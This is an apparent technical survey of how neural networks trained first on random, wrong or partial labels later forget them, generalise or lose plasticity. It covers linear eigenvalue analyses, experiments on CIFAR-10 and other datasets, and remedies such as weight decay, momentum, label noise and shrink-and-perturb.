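$$\left[1-(1-\alpha\lambda)^t\right]y_\lambda + (1-\alpha\lambda)^t\,y'_\lambda$$

where $y_\lambda$ and $y'_\lambda$ are the parts of the two sets of labels that lie in that direction. This is a weighted average that shifts from the wrong labels to the true ones. When the model has forgotten 30% of the wrong labels in some direction, it has learned exactly 30% of the true ones there. Forgetting and learning are the same process, so neither can come first.

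The model's predictions also don't reach zero in all directions at once. The prediction in a given direction crosses zero only if the wrong and true labels have opposite signs there, and the time of the crossing depends on that direction's eigenvalue. Even if the first stage had reversed every label, so that the predictions in all directions had to cross zero, those in directions with large eigenvalues would cross long before the others.

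### An illustration with three directions

Forgetting and learning can still progress at very different rates overall, because the two sets of labels are distributed differently among the directions. The numbers below are hypothetical and assume continuous-time training, in which the error in a direction shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\lambda t}$ by time *t*. The energy of a set of labels in a direction is the square of its component in that direction, so it shrinks by a factor of $e^{-2\lambda t}$.

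| Eigenvalue | True-label energy | Wrong-label energy | Fraction left at time 5 | True-label energy still unlearned | Wrong-label energy remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 33.3% | 0.005% | 0.004% | 0.002% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 33.3% | 36.8% | 3.3% | 12.3% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 33.3% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 30.2% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | about 4% | about 42% |

By time 5, the model has learned about 96% of the true-label energy but still has about 42% of the wrong-label energy. Reducing the wrong-label energy to 4% would take until about time 106, roughly twenty times as long.

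The uneven split for the true labels is realistic. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied very wide two-layer networks, whose errors approximately follow the same kind of equation. On pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the true labels lay much more in the directions with large eigenvalues than random labels did. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) describes the same contrast between correct and false labels. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so on average their energy is equal in every direction. A real dataset has thousands of slow directions rather than one or two, so most of the random labels' energy would be in those.

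In the illustration, the model also never comes close to a state of having learned nothing. If the two sets of labels have the same total energy and agree only as often as expected by chance, the total energy of the model's predictions never drops below about 89% of its starting value. This is because the model learns the true labels in the fastest direction almost as soon as it forgets the wrong ones there, while the wrong labels in the slower directions have hardly faded.

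The calculation assumes a first stage long enough to memorise the wrong labels completely. The directions in which the model is slowest to forget the wrong labels are also those in which it is slowest to memorise them. If the model had started at zero and trained on the wrong labels only until time 5, it would have learned little in those directions, and another 5 units of training on the true labels would leave 2% of the wrong-label energy.

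The random batches of SGD add noise, but the average gap between the two runs shrinks exactly as before. Weight decay makes it shrink faster. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, give the exact solution for kernel models, which are linear in their weights but can compare inputs in more complicated ways. With weight decay of strength β, the effect of the starting point fades in each direction at a rate of λ + β instead of λ, so the rate is never below β. In the illustration, weight decay of strength 0.1 would reduce the wrong-label energy left at time 5 from 42% to about 16%. However, the model could then never fit the true labels fully. In the slowest direction, it would end at only 9% of the correct value.

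### What controls the shape of ordinary training

The same equation helps explain why ordinary training stays in such a low-dimensional region of prediction space. Mao and colleagues calculated how many dimensions it takes to describe the paths of many linear models that start from different random weights and train on the same data. They found that this number depends on how steeply the eigenvalues of the data decay, how large the targets are relative to the initial weights, and how many steps training lasts.

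They assumed that each eigenvalue is smaller than the one before by a constant factor $e^{-c}$, with a larger *c* giving a steeper decay. Pictures, text and sound recordings all have eigenvalues that fall off sharply. The number of directions in which training has had time to remove most of the starting error is then roughly

$$\frac{\ln(2\alpha T)}{c}$$

after *T* steps. With α close to 1, 1,000 steps cover about 15 directions if *c* is 0.5 and about 76 if *c* is 0.1. Because of the logarithm, training ten times as long adds only about five directions in the steep case. Longer training generally spreads the paths over more dimensions, but if the initial weights are small and the data's eigenvalues decay slowly, it can also bring the models together as they all fit the data.

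The scale of the targets affects how similar the models' training paths are. Mao and colleagues drew both the initial weights and the true weights, which generate the targets, from bell-shaped distributions. If the true weights are much larger, the models start close together compared with how far they have to travel, so they follow nearly the same path. When the spread of the true weights was at least about nine times that of the initial weights, then over a broad range of decay rates and training times, fewer than three dimensions captured 95% of the variation. Larger initial weights made the paths spread out, especially when the eigenvalues decayed slowly.

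Predictions from large random initial weights fade much faster than memorised random labels, although in both cases the network starts with predictions far from zero. Random weights produce predictions whose energy in each direction is proportional to the eigenvalue. In the illustration, that would put about 90%, 9% and 1% of the energy in the three directions, almost the same split as for the true labels, and only about 4% would remain at time 5.

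### Ten distant starting points on artificial data

This difference affects how to read an experiment on artificial data in Mao and colleagues' 2023 study. They drew 5,000 training examples with 200 features each from a bell-shaped distribution. In one version, the top ten of the 200 directions accounted for over 99% of the variation, according to the formula they used for the eigenvalues. In the other, the data varied by nearly the same amount in every direction. A small random network, the teacher, assigned each example to one of five classes, and other networks then learned these labels with the cross-entropy loss.

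Mao and colleagues started networks far from ignorance without first training them on wrong labels. They drew the weights of a network with one hidden layer from a standard normal distribution, without the usual scaling down, so the untrained network gave one class a probability close to 1 instead of about 0.2 for each of the five. They chose ten such starting regions, or corners, and created 50 sets of initial weights near each. Training each set with every combination of two optimisers and two weight-decay settings gave 200 runs per corner.

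When the eigenvalues decayed steeply, runs from different corners quickly converged to the same path before heading to the truth, although they spread out somewhat near the end. The runs stayed more clearly separated when the eigenvalues were nearly equal. A few dimensions were enough to describe the trajectories in both cases, but the top three captured more when the decay was steep. The comparison relies on the shares captured by the top dimensions and on maps of the predictions, so it doesn't measure how far apart the runs were at each stage.

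The linear equation predicts this contrast. If all the eigenvalues are equal, every error shrinks at the same rate, so each run moves in a straight line from its corner to the truth and meets the others only at the end. If the eigenvalues decay steeply, nearly all the energy of the random starting predictions lies in the few fastest directions, and training removes that energy almost immediately.

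The same equation predicts that steep eigenvalue decay speeds up merging from large random weights but delays it from memorised random labels, relative to how much of the true task the model has learned. When 4% of the true-label energy is left to learn, a model with equal eigenvalues would also have 4% of the wrong-label energy left to forget, while a model with the steep eigenvalues in the illustration would have 42%. The artificial-data experiment is therefore weak evidence about what happens after training on wrong labels.

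### Why real networks merge sooner

Unlike the linear model in the illustration, most of the retrained CIFAR-10 networks merged with the ordinary trajectory early. The networks also came much closer to ignorance than the linear model does. Apart from the lenient threshold for merging, the networks violate two assumptions of the linear calculation, since they trained with a classification loss and their features could change.

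Converting a classifier's scores into probabilities can hide a trace of the wrong labels. Suppose "dog" scores 8 points higher than "ship" in an ordinary network but only 6 points higher in a retrained one. If only these two classes matter, the probability of "dog" is 0.9997 in the first network and 0.9975 in the second, so the predictions look almost identical even though the scores differ considerably. This can make networks appear to merge late in training, when they are confident, but it doesn't explain why they merge early.

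The cross-entropy loss also changes how strongly each example affects the weights. Its gradient with respect to a score is the predicted probability minus the target, so it is close to zero when the network is confident of the right answer and near its maximum size when the network is confidently wrong. Different images therefore drive training at different times, and the errors no longer shrink at a constant rate in each direction. This could make merging happen earlier, but measuring how much earlier would require a two-stage experiment with both losses.

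The closest available test mixed random and true labels in a single training stage. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained networks on 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels and 1,400 automobiles labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. In models with fixed features and in small or shallow networks, the test error on new cats and dogs eventually rose as the model memorised the automobiles. In larger, deeper convolutional and residual networks, it hardly rose, even after they fitted every random label. This happened with the squared error and with cross-entropy combined with data augmentation and other common additions. The choice of loss therefore doesn't seem to account for the difference between deep networks and fixed-feature models in that experiment. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how the features that deep networks learn produce this difference.

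In a deep network, *K* depends on the hidden layers, so it changes as they learn. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) compared the hidden layer of a network trained on entirely random labels with that of a network with fixed random weights. The two were not equivalent, and the trained layer appeared to encode information about the random labels. A network first trained on random labels therefore starts its second stage with a different *K* from an untrained network's.

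This could make the wrong labels easier to forget. If the hidden layer has learned features that fit the random labels, the pattern of those labels may now have a large eigenvalue, and training would remove it quickly. That would explain early merging, but confirming it would require measuring *K* at the start of the second stage and checking how the wrong labels are distributed among its directions.

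Experiments have shown more directly that a first stage on random labels can speed up later learning. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on artificial tasks, including sparse parity, where the label depends on whether an even or odd number of a few hidden features are negative. Training on a small set with random labels and then on a much larger set with true labels was faster than training on the large set from the start.

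Their explanation is that the first layer's updates are proportional to the size of the second layer's weights, which start out small. Chance regularities in a small dataset make those weights grow quickly, whether the labels are true or random. In support, they found that choosing suitable initial weight sizes for the layers, or giving each layer its own learning rate, could remove the small dataset's advantage. They do not expect the same speed-up in linear regression.

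However, this experiment measured how quickly the networks learned the new task, not how quickly they forgot the old labels. Larger weights that multiplied *K* by a constant would speed up both equally. The retrained network would merge in fewer epochs, but it would have learned just as much of the true task by then. *K* would have to change by different amounts in different directions to explain why the CIFAR-10 networks merged so early in their progress.

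Changing features can also slow learning. The simplest case is a two-layer linear network with one weight in each layer, *a* and *b*, which multiplies its input by *ab*. Suppose it has learned *ab* = −1 and must now learn *ab* = 1. The error in *ab* shrinks at a rate proportional to *a*² + *b*², which corresponds to *K*. If training starts at *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, both weights shrink towards zero and the network stalls there, so it forgets the old task but never learns the new one. If *a* starts at 1.1 instead, the network does learn the new task, but *a*² + *b*² falls from 2.21 to 0.21 by the time *ab* reaches zero, which slows learning.

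*From Lazy to Rich* (2024) analyses this problem, called reversal learning, for two-layer linear networks of any size. Whether the network stalls or succeeds depends on how the initial weights are balanced between the layers. The example shows that a network with changing features can slow down near ignorance, even though a linear model with a fixed *K* need not pass through it. Changing features could therefore explain the early merging on CIFAR-10, but they do not guarantee it.

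### Whether the final weights keep a trace

A linear model with more weights than training examples can also fit the labels in many ways, so the first stage could in principle determine which fit training reaches. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, use the fact that gradient descent always ends at the setting closest to where it started. If *X* is the table of inputs, with one row per example, training to zero squared error changes the weights by

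$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + X^{+}(y - Xw_{\text{old}})$$

The term in brackets is the required change in the predictions. Multiplying it by $X^{+}$, the pseudo-inverse of *X*, gives the smallest change in the weights that produces this change in the predictions.

In the random-label experiment, both stages use the same inputs. Starting from weights $w_0$, the first stage produces weights $w_1$ that predict exactly *y'*. The second stage then gives

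$$w_2 = w_1 + X^{+}(y-y') = w_0 + X^{+}(y'-Xw_0) + X^{+}(y-y') = w_0 + X^{+}(y-Xw_0)$$

The wrong labels cancel, leaving the same weights as training on the true labels alone, so the two models give the same output on every new input. Evron and colleagues prove their main results for tasks that a single set of weights can fit simultaneously. No weights can fit both the wrong and the true labels, but this calculation only requires that the model can fit each set separately.

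A linear model trained by gradient descent cannot fit the true labels perfectly and still do worse on new examples because it was first trained on wrong ones. Each step of gradient descent adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the first stage moves the weights only in directions that the second stage can also correct. Only one set of weights that the model can reach this way fits the true labels. If training stops early, some effect of the wrong labels may remain, but it must appear as error on the training examples.

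If the second stage uses different inputs, the wrong labels from the first stage can still affect the final weights. For example, suppose a linear model has two weights, both starting at zero. The first stage has one example, with features (1, 1) and a wrong label of 1, and moves the weights to (0.5, 0.5). The second stage has one example, with features (1, 0) and label −1, and moves them to (−1, 0.5). The second weight doesn't change because the second feature is zero. Without the first stage, the weights would have ended at (−1, 0). Both models fit the second example perfectly, but on a new input of (1, 1), the model trained in two stages predicts −0.5 and the other predicts −1.

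In general, the trace is the part of the first stage's change that is perpendicular to every input in the second dataset. It can be larger in a model with more weights, because the two datasets' inputs can then lie in more separate directions. *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model* (Goldfarb and Hand, 2025) proves that with enough surplus weights, a linear model trained on two tasks in sequence still performs well on the first. The paper studies this as a way to prevent unwanted forgetting, but if the first task's labels were wrong, the same property would preserve the errors. Weight decay would gradually remove them, since it shrinks the weights even in directions perpendicular to every training input.

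A linear model retains no trace of the first training stage if the second dataset includes all the inputs of the first, however many new ones it adds. This makes it a useful comparison for warm-starting, in which a network trains on part of a dataset and then on all of it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) studies warm-starting with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, training them for 70 epochs on a random part of the data and then for another 70 on all of it. It suggests that replacing features a network has learned may be much harder than replacing random ones, which are designed to be easy to overwrite. A linear model doesn't have this difficulty because its features are fixed.

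The CIFAR-10 networks used the same photographs in both stages and fitted the true labels, yet they ended with a higher test error. A linear model trained to zero squared error could not have done this, so wrong labels alone are not enough to cause lasting damage. Changed features are the most obvious cause, but cross-entropy also matters because it never reaches exactly zero. The weights therefore never converge, and even a linear classifier could still depend on the first stage when training stops. Repeating the second stage with the hidden layers frozen would help separate these causes. The damage should largely disappear if it comes from changes during the second stage, but remain if the features from the first stage are themselves worse.

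## Test accuracy after a first stage on random labels

Liu and colleagues measured how much a first stage on random labels lowers the test accuracy of deep networks. They used four architectures and four image datasets, and found that with plain SGD the drop in accuracy persisted in all of them.

The architectures were VGG16, a plain stack of convolutional layers; ResNet18 and ResNet50, which are residual networks; and DenseNet40, in which later layers also receive the outputs of earlier ones. The datasets were CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes; CINIC-10, which has 90,000 training images; and Restricted ImageNet, which has about 123,000 photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

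### How the first stage worked

In the first stage, Liu and colleagues made several copies of every training image, blanked out a random share of the pixels in each copy, and gave each copy its own random label. This was harsher than having the network memorise one random label per image. Three copies of the same dog photo might be labelled "ship", "frog" and "truck", and the network could tell them apart only by which pixels were missing. It trained on these copies with plain SGD until it fitted all of them or stopped improving. The procedure needs the images but not their true labels.

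On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the pixels blanked, more copies lowered the final test accuracy, steeply at first and then more gradually. More copies also make the first stage longer, so this result doesn't separate the effect of its difficulty from the effect of its length. *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024) varied only the length, using a two-layer network and 20,000 handwritten digits. The more epochs the network spent on random labels, the higher its test error after 200 epochs on the correct ones.

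In the second stage, Liu and colleagues trained the networks on the original images with their true labels. Nearly all reached 100% training accuracy about as fast as networks that started from random weights, but their test accuracy was much lower. ResNet18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.8% when it started from random weights and 56.0% when it had first trained on random labels, so the first stage nearly tripled the test error. The largest drop, about 40%, was on CIFAR-100, while DenseNet40's accuracy fell comparatively little.

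Liu and colleagues illustrated such a bad solution by training a network to separate two clusters of 50 points in a plane. Starting from random weights, the network learned a simple boundary well away from both clusters. After memorising random labels and then learning the true ones, it classified every point correctly, but its boundary was convoluted and passed close to many of the points, so a new point from either cluster could easily fall on the wrong side.

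The image networks had a similar weakness. After the random-label stage and plain SGD, small image changes chosen to cause mistakes lowered ResNet50's accuracy more than they lowered an ordinary network's. Its weights were also larger by several measures. Finding one number that reliably identifies these solutions is harder. *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024) repeated the two-stage procedure with three other networks and again produced models that generalised poorly. Two of them scored as simpler than their ordinary counterparts on a proposed measure of complexity based on the geometry of the training path.

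### Which additions to plain SGD help

Liu and colleagues then trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with every combination of data augmentation, weight decay and momentum in the second stage:

| Added to plain SGD | Test accuracy from random weights | Test accuracy after random labels | Gap, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% | 28.8 |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% | 4.0 |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% | 4.2 |
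| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% | 0.2 |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% | 0.5 |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% | 0.7 |
| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% | 0.1 |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that any one addition largely undoes the damage and that any two make the result independent of the starting point. Their figures differ slightly from this summary. Momentum alone left a gap no larger than the variation between runs, while augmentation and momentum together left a slightly larger one. Weight decay alone was unreliable after random labels, with results varying by about 3.7 percentage points between runs, compared with less than 0.1 when training started from random weights.

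Momentum may have succeeded simply because it made the steps effectively larger. With a coefficient of 0.9, a gradient that keeps pointing the same way eventually moves the weights ten times as far per step, since 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and Liu and colleagues used the same learning rates with and without momentum. They also warn that an unusual schedule, such as a few steps at a huge learning rate, might let plain SGD escape. The 28.8-point gap therefore applies to plain SGD with a standard schedule. The usual additions to plain SGD might also have removed most of the higher test error that Mao and colleagues found.

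### Repairing a bad solution or leaving it

The distance the weights travel gives some idea of how the two outcomes arise. Liu and colleagues measured the distance from starting weights $W_1$ to final weights $W_2$ as

$$d(W_1,W_2)=\frac{\lVert W_1-W_2\rVert}{\lVert W_2\rVert}$$

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squares of all the weights. A distance of 0.2 means that the change was a fifth of the size of the final weights.

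For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, memorising the random labels moved the weights 0.87 from their random initial values. Learning the true labels with plain SGD then moved them only another 0.21, and they ended 0.88 from their initial values. The second stage therefore left most of the first stage's movement in place. It seems to have repaired the bad solution just enough to fit the true labels, which would explain why the convoluted boundary survived.

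With all three additions, the distance from the random-label solution was 12.4, about 60 times the distance with plain SGD. However, much of this difference arises because the formula divides by the size of the final weights, which weight decay shrinks. A distance of 12.4 implies that the starting weights were between 11.4 and 13.4 times as large as the final ones. Relative to the size of the starting weights, the network therefore moved by about 1, roughly five times the figure of about 0.2 for plain SGD.

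Even this distance doesn't prove that the network escaped. Shrinking every weight to a thirteenth of its value would produce almost the same distance, and batch normalisation largely cancels such a change, so the network could still compute much the same function. The test accuracy of 95.3% from both starting points is better evidence of escape, although the two groups of networks may still have made different mistakes or differed in their hidden layers.

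### Escaping with label noise

Plain SGD tends to stay near a bad solution once the network fits every training image. The gradient of the loss is then close to zero on every batch, so the random choice of batch no longer moves the weights much. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, tested whether adding noise to the labels would make the weights move again.

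A ResNet18 that had memorised random labels and then learned the true ones fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly but scored only 48% on the test images. Further training on the true labels, with each label changed at random with probability 0.2 at each step, raised its test accuracy to within 1% of that of a network trained by ordinary SGD from random weights. The experiment used neither weight decay nor augmentation.

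The new random label errors could repair the damage from the first stage because they changed every time an image came up. The first-stage labels were fixed, so the network could memorise them. The new errors gave it nothing consistent to memorise and only kept the weights jittering around a solution.

This jitter favours flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. If the loss has curvature *h* in some direction and the weights jitter along it with variance *v*, the average loss rises by about *hv*/2. Many weight settings fit the training set perfectly, and the network drifts towards those where the jitter costs least. For squared error and small steps, Damian and colleagues proved that SGD with label noise approaches a stationary point of

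$$L(\theta)+\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4B}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2L(\theta)$$

where *L* is the training loss, η the learning rate, σ² the variance of the noise and *B* the batch size. The last factor is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Larger steps and smaller batches strengthen the preference for flatness, and a momentum of 0.9 makes it ten times as strong. In the experiment, test accuracy rose as this sum fell, although a correlation over three runs from each start doesn't show that flatness caused the improvement.

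Label noise may also make it easier for features to change. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) analyses a simple case. The noise makes the second layer's weights oscillate, which gradually shrinks the first layer's weights. The network moves from having almost fixed features to learning new ones.

### When the first-stage labels are correct

A first stage on correct labels can also lower test accuracy. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks on a random half of a correctly labelled dataset, and then on all of it. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way with SGD reached 51.7% accuracy on held-out images, compared with 56.2% for one trained on all the data from the start. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%. The accuracies are low because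 they used a small learning rate and no augmentation, and held out a third of the data.

Logistic regression, a linear classifier, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy in every test, much as the calculations for linear models suggest. Even a few epochs on half the data lowered the ResNet's final accuracy, so the network did not have to finish memorising the first set for this to happen.

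Ash and Adams then tried many combinations of batch size and learning rate. Some warm-started networks generalised as well as networks trained from scratch, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights also had little correlation with their weights from the first stage. Ash and Adams interpret this to mean that the networks that generalised well had forgotten most of what they learned in the first stage, and so lost their head start.

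Warm-starting and random labels differ in how much data the first stage uses and in whether its labels are correct. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, varied the two separately. Their first stage used between 10% and 100% of the images and replaced up to half of the labels with random ones. Their second stage used all the images, correctly labeled. Smaller subsets and noisier labels each lowered the final test accuracy, and combining them lowered it more than either did alone.

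Lee and colleagues also included a control that Mao and colleagues did not. They gave every network the same number of updates in the first stage, including the networks that saw all the images with correct labels. Test accuracy still fell as the share of random labels rose, so the length of the first stage cannot explain all of the loss in accuracy. Lee and colleagues did not test entirely random labels.

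### Poor generalisation and loss of plasticity

All these networks could still learn the second training set. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, they reached nearly perfect training accuracy despite their lower test accuracy. Researchers often call such results a loss of plasticity, but the term also has a stricter sense, that a network can no longer fit new data or fits it much more slowly. A network can generalise badly without losing plasticity in this stricter sense.

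Repeated training on random labels can leave a network unable to fit even its training data. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a four-layer fully connected network on handwritten digits, giving every image a new random label at the start of each task. At first the network memorised all the labels, but after 50 tasks its training accuracy was no better than chance. Weight decay kept a ResNet-18 close to perfect training accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a larger image collection, but did not help the fully connected network.

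They also tested a more gradual change of labels, which bears on whether forgetting first is useful. The target for each image moved from the old label to equal probabilities for every class, and then to the new label, so the network was trained to forget the old labels before learning the new ones. When the targets moved 2% of the way at each step, the fully connected network kept nearly perfect training accuracy throughout.

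With steps of 50%, the network's only intermediate target was equal probabilities. This slowed the decline in its ability to learn but did not prevent it. Returning to equal probabilities was therefore not enough to restore that ability, as one would expect if the weights remained different from fresh ones. Gradually replacing old examples with new ones also largely preserved the ability to learn, without using equal probabilities as a target, so that step was not necessary either. Liu and Mou suggest that small changes let the weights follow a good solution as it moves, whereas a sudden change can leave them in a poor one.

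Larger networks can lose plasticity too, though more slowly. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent individual words. The models cycled through eight languages, and at intervals a copy of each model trained on Vietnamese, which was not one of them. Learning the eight languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model began to learn it less efficiently. This decline began later in larger models, approximately according to

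$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

where *P* is the number of weights and *T* the number of language blocks, each of 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Doubling the size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula puts its onset at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights, which is an extrapolation to more than three times the largest size tested.

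Three smaller models also declined when all eight languages were mixed throughout training, so sudden changes of task are not the only cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimiser before each block, so the problem probably lies in the weights. They looked for a common cause in weight size, inactive units and the behaviour of the attention layers, but none of these matched the decline in every model.

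### Which remedies work

Methods that preserve plasticity, a network's ability to fit new data, do not necessarily improve test accuracy. Lee and colleagues compared remedies for networks first trained on a tenth of the images, with half the labels random. Four plasticity-preserving methods, including one that resets inactive units, made the training loss fall faster, but none improved test accuracy. Weight decay and data augmentation improved it but did not completely close the gap.

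This result partly conflicts with that of Liu and colleagues, who found no gap when they used their full set of additions. Lee and colleagues used a version of Adam and a much smaller first dataset, and either difference could explain the conflict. Ash and Adams also found that weight decay did not close the gap, but their usual learning rate was 0.001, a hundredth of the rate Liu and colleagues used at the start of the second stage.

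Ash and Adams had more success with a method they call shrink and perturb. Before the second stage, it multiplies every weight by a number below 1 and adds a little random noise. In a simple three-layer network, multiplying the weights by 0.6 multiplies the final scores by 0.6³, or 0.216. If "dog" led "ship" by 8 points, it now leads by 1.7, and with only these two classes its probability falls from 0.9997 to 0.85. The predictions become less confident, but the ranking of the classes stays the same. When Ash and Adams added CIFAR-10 images 1,000 at a time, a ResNet treated this way before each addition matched the accuracy of networks retrained from scratch and trained much faster. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the most effective single remedy was a version that moved the weights 80% of the way back to their original values.

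Shrinking the weights also makes later updates larger in comparison with them. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* proposes controlling this ratio directly. If multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change a network's output, the effective learning rate of gradient descent is

$$\tilde\eta=\frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}$$

where θ is the list of weights. As the weights grow, the same nominal learning rate η has less and less effect. The proposed remedy keeps the size of the weights fixed and raises the learning rate again when the data change, before gradually lowering it. On CIFAR-10, this gave the same final test accuracy whether the first stage had used 10%, 50% or all of the images. Raising the learning rate without fixing the size of the weights worked less well, and the hidden features changed less.

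The idea comes from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. A small network of the kind used in language models learned a fifth of all possible sums in a form of clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap round after 116. Raising its effective learning rate could trigger generalisation even after several hundred thousand steps at a rate too low to produce it. The researchers suggest that larger effective steps let a network replace memorising features, whether these come from its random start or from earlier training. However, one version of the network failed to generalise until they also applied weight decay to its normalisation layers. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, repeatedly raising the effective learning rate sometimes made training unstable.

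The effective learning rate may also explain much of what Liu and colleagues found. Their full recipe left ResNet18 with weights less than a tenth as large as they were after the random-label stage, which would raise the effective rate more than a hundredfold at the same nominal rate. Momentum would multiply it by another ten. Augmentation probably works differently. It changes the images so often that the gradients keep from shrinking toward zero, much as they do with fresh label noise. The warm-starting tests of the new method used correct labels, so its effect on a network that has memorised random labels still needs to be measured.

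A 2026 method changes the weights just once, between the two stages. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, replace each layer's table of weights *W* with

$$\widetilde W=W(W^\top W)^{-1/2}$$

This is the closest table to the learned *W* that stretches every direction equally. A layer that had come to amplify a few patterns and almost suppress the rest would amplify them all equally again. After a first stage on 10% of CIFAR-10, this method gave a ResNet-18 higher test accuracy than shrink and perturb or methods that reset individual units. With a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, another method of shrinking the weights did better.

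Han and colleagues also tested a small language model that trained first on Wikipedia articles and then on a mixture of those and other web pages. The model lost some plasticity in the first stage, but resetting all its weights before the second stage still gave worse results than continuing to train. The reset restored plasticity but also erased useful things the model had learned about language. Their method did better than either approach.

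## What earlier training leaves in the hidden layers

Test accuracy measures how much harm a first stage does but doesn't locate the harm inside the network. Of the studies that have looked for it in the hidden layers, two suggest that early training does more lasting harm when it is partly useful than when it is useless. This is hard to reconcile with the large damage that random labels do under plain SGD, since memorising random labels is close to useless.

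### Bad data that improves gradually

In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Igl, Farquhar and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 epochs. For the first 1,000 epochs, some networks trained on flawed data, which the researchers improved a little after each epoch. For the last 1,500, every network trained on the full dataset with correct labels.

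The researchers corrupted or limited the training data in three ways. Some networks started with a wrong label on every image, and each wrong label stayed the same until the correct one replaced it. Others also started with wrong labels, but the researchers redrew those not yet corrected every epoch. The rest had correct labels throughout but started with a small part of the dataset, to which the researchers steadily added more images. They repeated images for these networks so that every network received the same number of updates per epoch.

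| Data in the first 1,000 epochs | Final training error | Final test error | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset, correct labels | 0.17% | 14.8% | 85.2% |
| Wrong labels, redrawn every epoch | 0.19% | 16.8% | 83.2% |
| Wrong labels, fixed until corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% | 80.8% |
| Growing dataset, correct labels | 0.18% | 23.4% | 76.6% |

All the networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, but those first trained on flawed data remained less accurate on the test images. Their test accuracy had levelled off, so more training was unlikely to help. The growing dataset lowered test accuracy the most, even though its labels were always correct. Wrong labels that stayed the same, which a network can memorise, lowered accuracy about twice as much as wrong labels that were redrawn.

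All these networks trained with momentum and weight decay, so the two additions did not prevent the damage here.

### A fixed mixture followed by correct data

When labels improve gradually, a network trains on many levels of label quality, from almost useless to almost perfect. To separate the effects of these levels, Igl and colleagues ran a simpler version with two stages. For the first 700 epochs, a fixed fraction *f* of the labels were correct or, in the dataset-size experiment, a fixed fraction *f* of the images were available. Each network then trained for 800 epochs on the full, correct dataset.

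After each stage, they trained a linear probe on the last hidden layer, using the correct labels. The probe's test accuracy after the first stage measures how useful the early features are for the true task. Its accuracy after the second stage measures how well the final features generalise.

The least useful first stages gave a probe accuracy of about 30%, and the networks recovered almost fully. When the early features gave a probe accuracy of about 60%, final accuracy was markedly lower. The harm disappeared as *f* approached 1. All three kinds of flawed data produced this dip in final accuracy between the two extremes, although a reduced dataset produced it at much smaller values of *f*.

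Igl and colleagues explain the dip with their legacy feature hypothesis. A feature here is an aspect of the picture that the hidden layers respond to. They propose that a network tends to reuse features it already has instead of learning new ones. For example, a network trained on a few hundred pictures of ships might have learned to detect blue water. Blue water also helps identify most of the ships in the full dataset, so the network keeps the feature and learns to handle the exceptions, although hull shape would be a better guide to new pictures.

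The hypothesis makes two predictions. The first is that early features do lasting harm only if they are relevant to the new task but worse than those the network could have learned. The network would not reuse irrelevant features, and reusing the best ones would do no harm. The probe results fit this prediction. They also count against the idea that the first stage harms a network mainly by switching off its units or otherwise making it less able to learn. If that were the case, the least useful first stages should have done at least as much damage as more useful ones.

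The other prediction is that a network with legacy features needs more features in total, because each one generalises to fewer images. To test this, Igl and colleagues recorded the last hidden layer's responses to the 10,000 test images and calculated their singular values, which measure how strongly the responses vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. After a moderately useful first stage, the responses spread over more directions than after a useless or a perfect one. This is weaker evidence for reuse, because a network that relied more on memorising individual images might show the same pattern.

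Gradient descent could produce this reuse because, if the existing features already separate most of the classes, adjusting the last layer removes much of the loss. The gradients then shrink before the earlier layers have changed much. If the features are useless, the loss stays high until the hidden layers change. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) reports a related pattern in networks that learned a series of tasks with shuffled images of handwritten digits, where the features changed less when the tasks were more similar.

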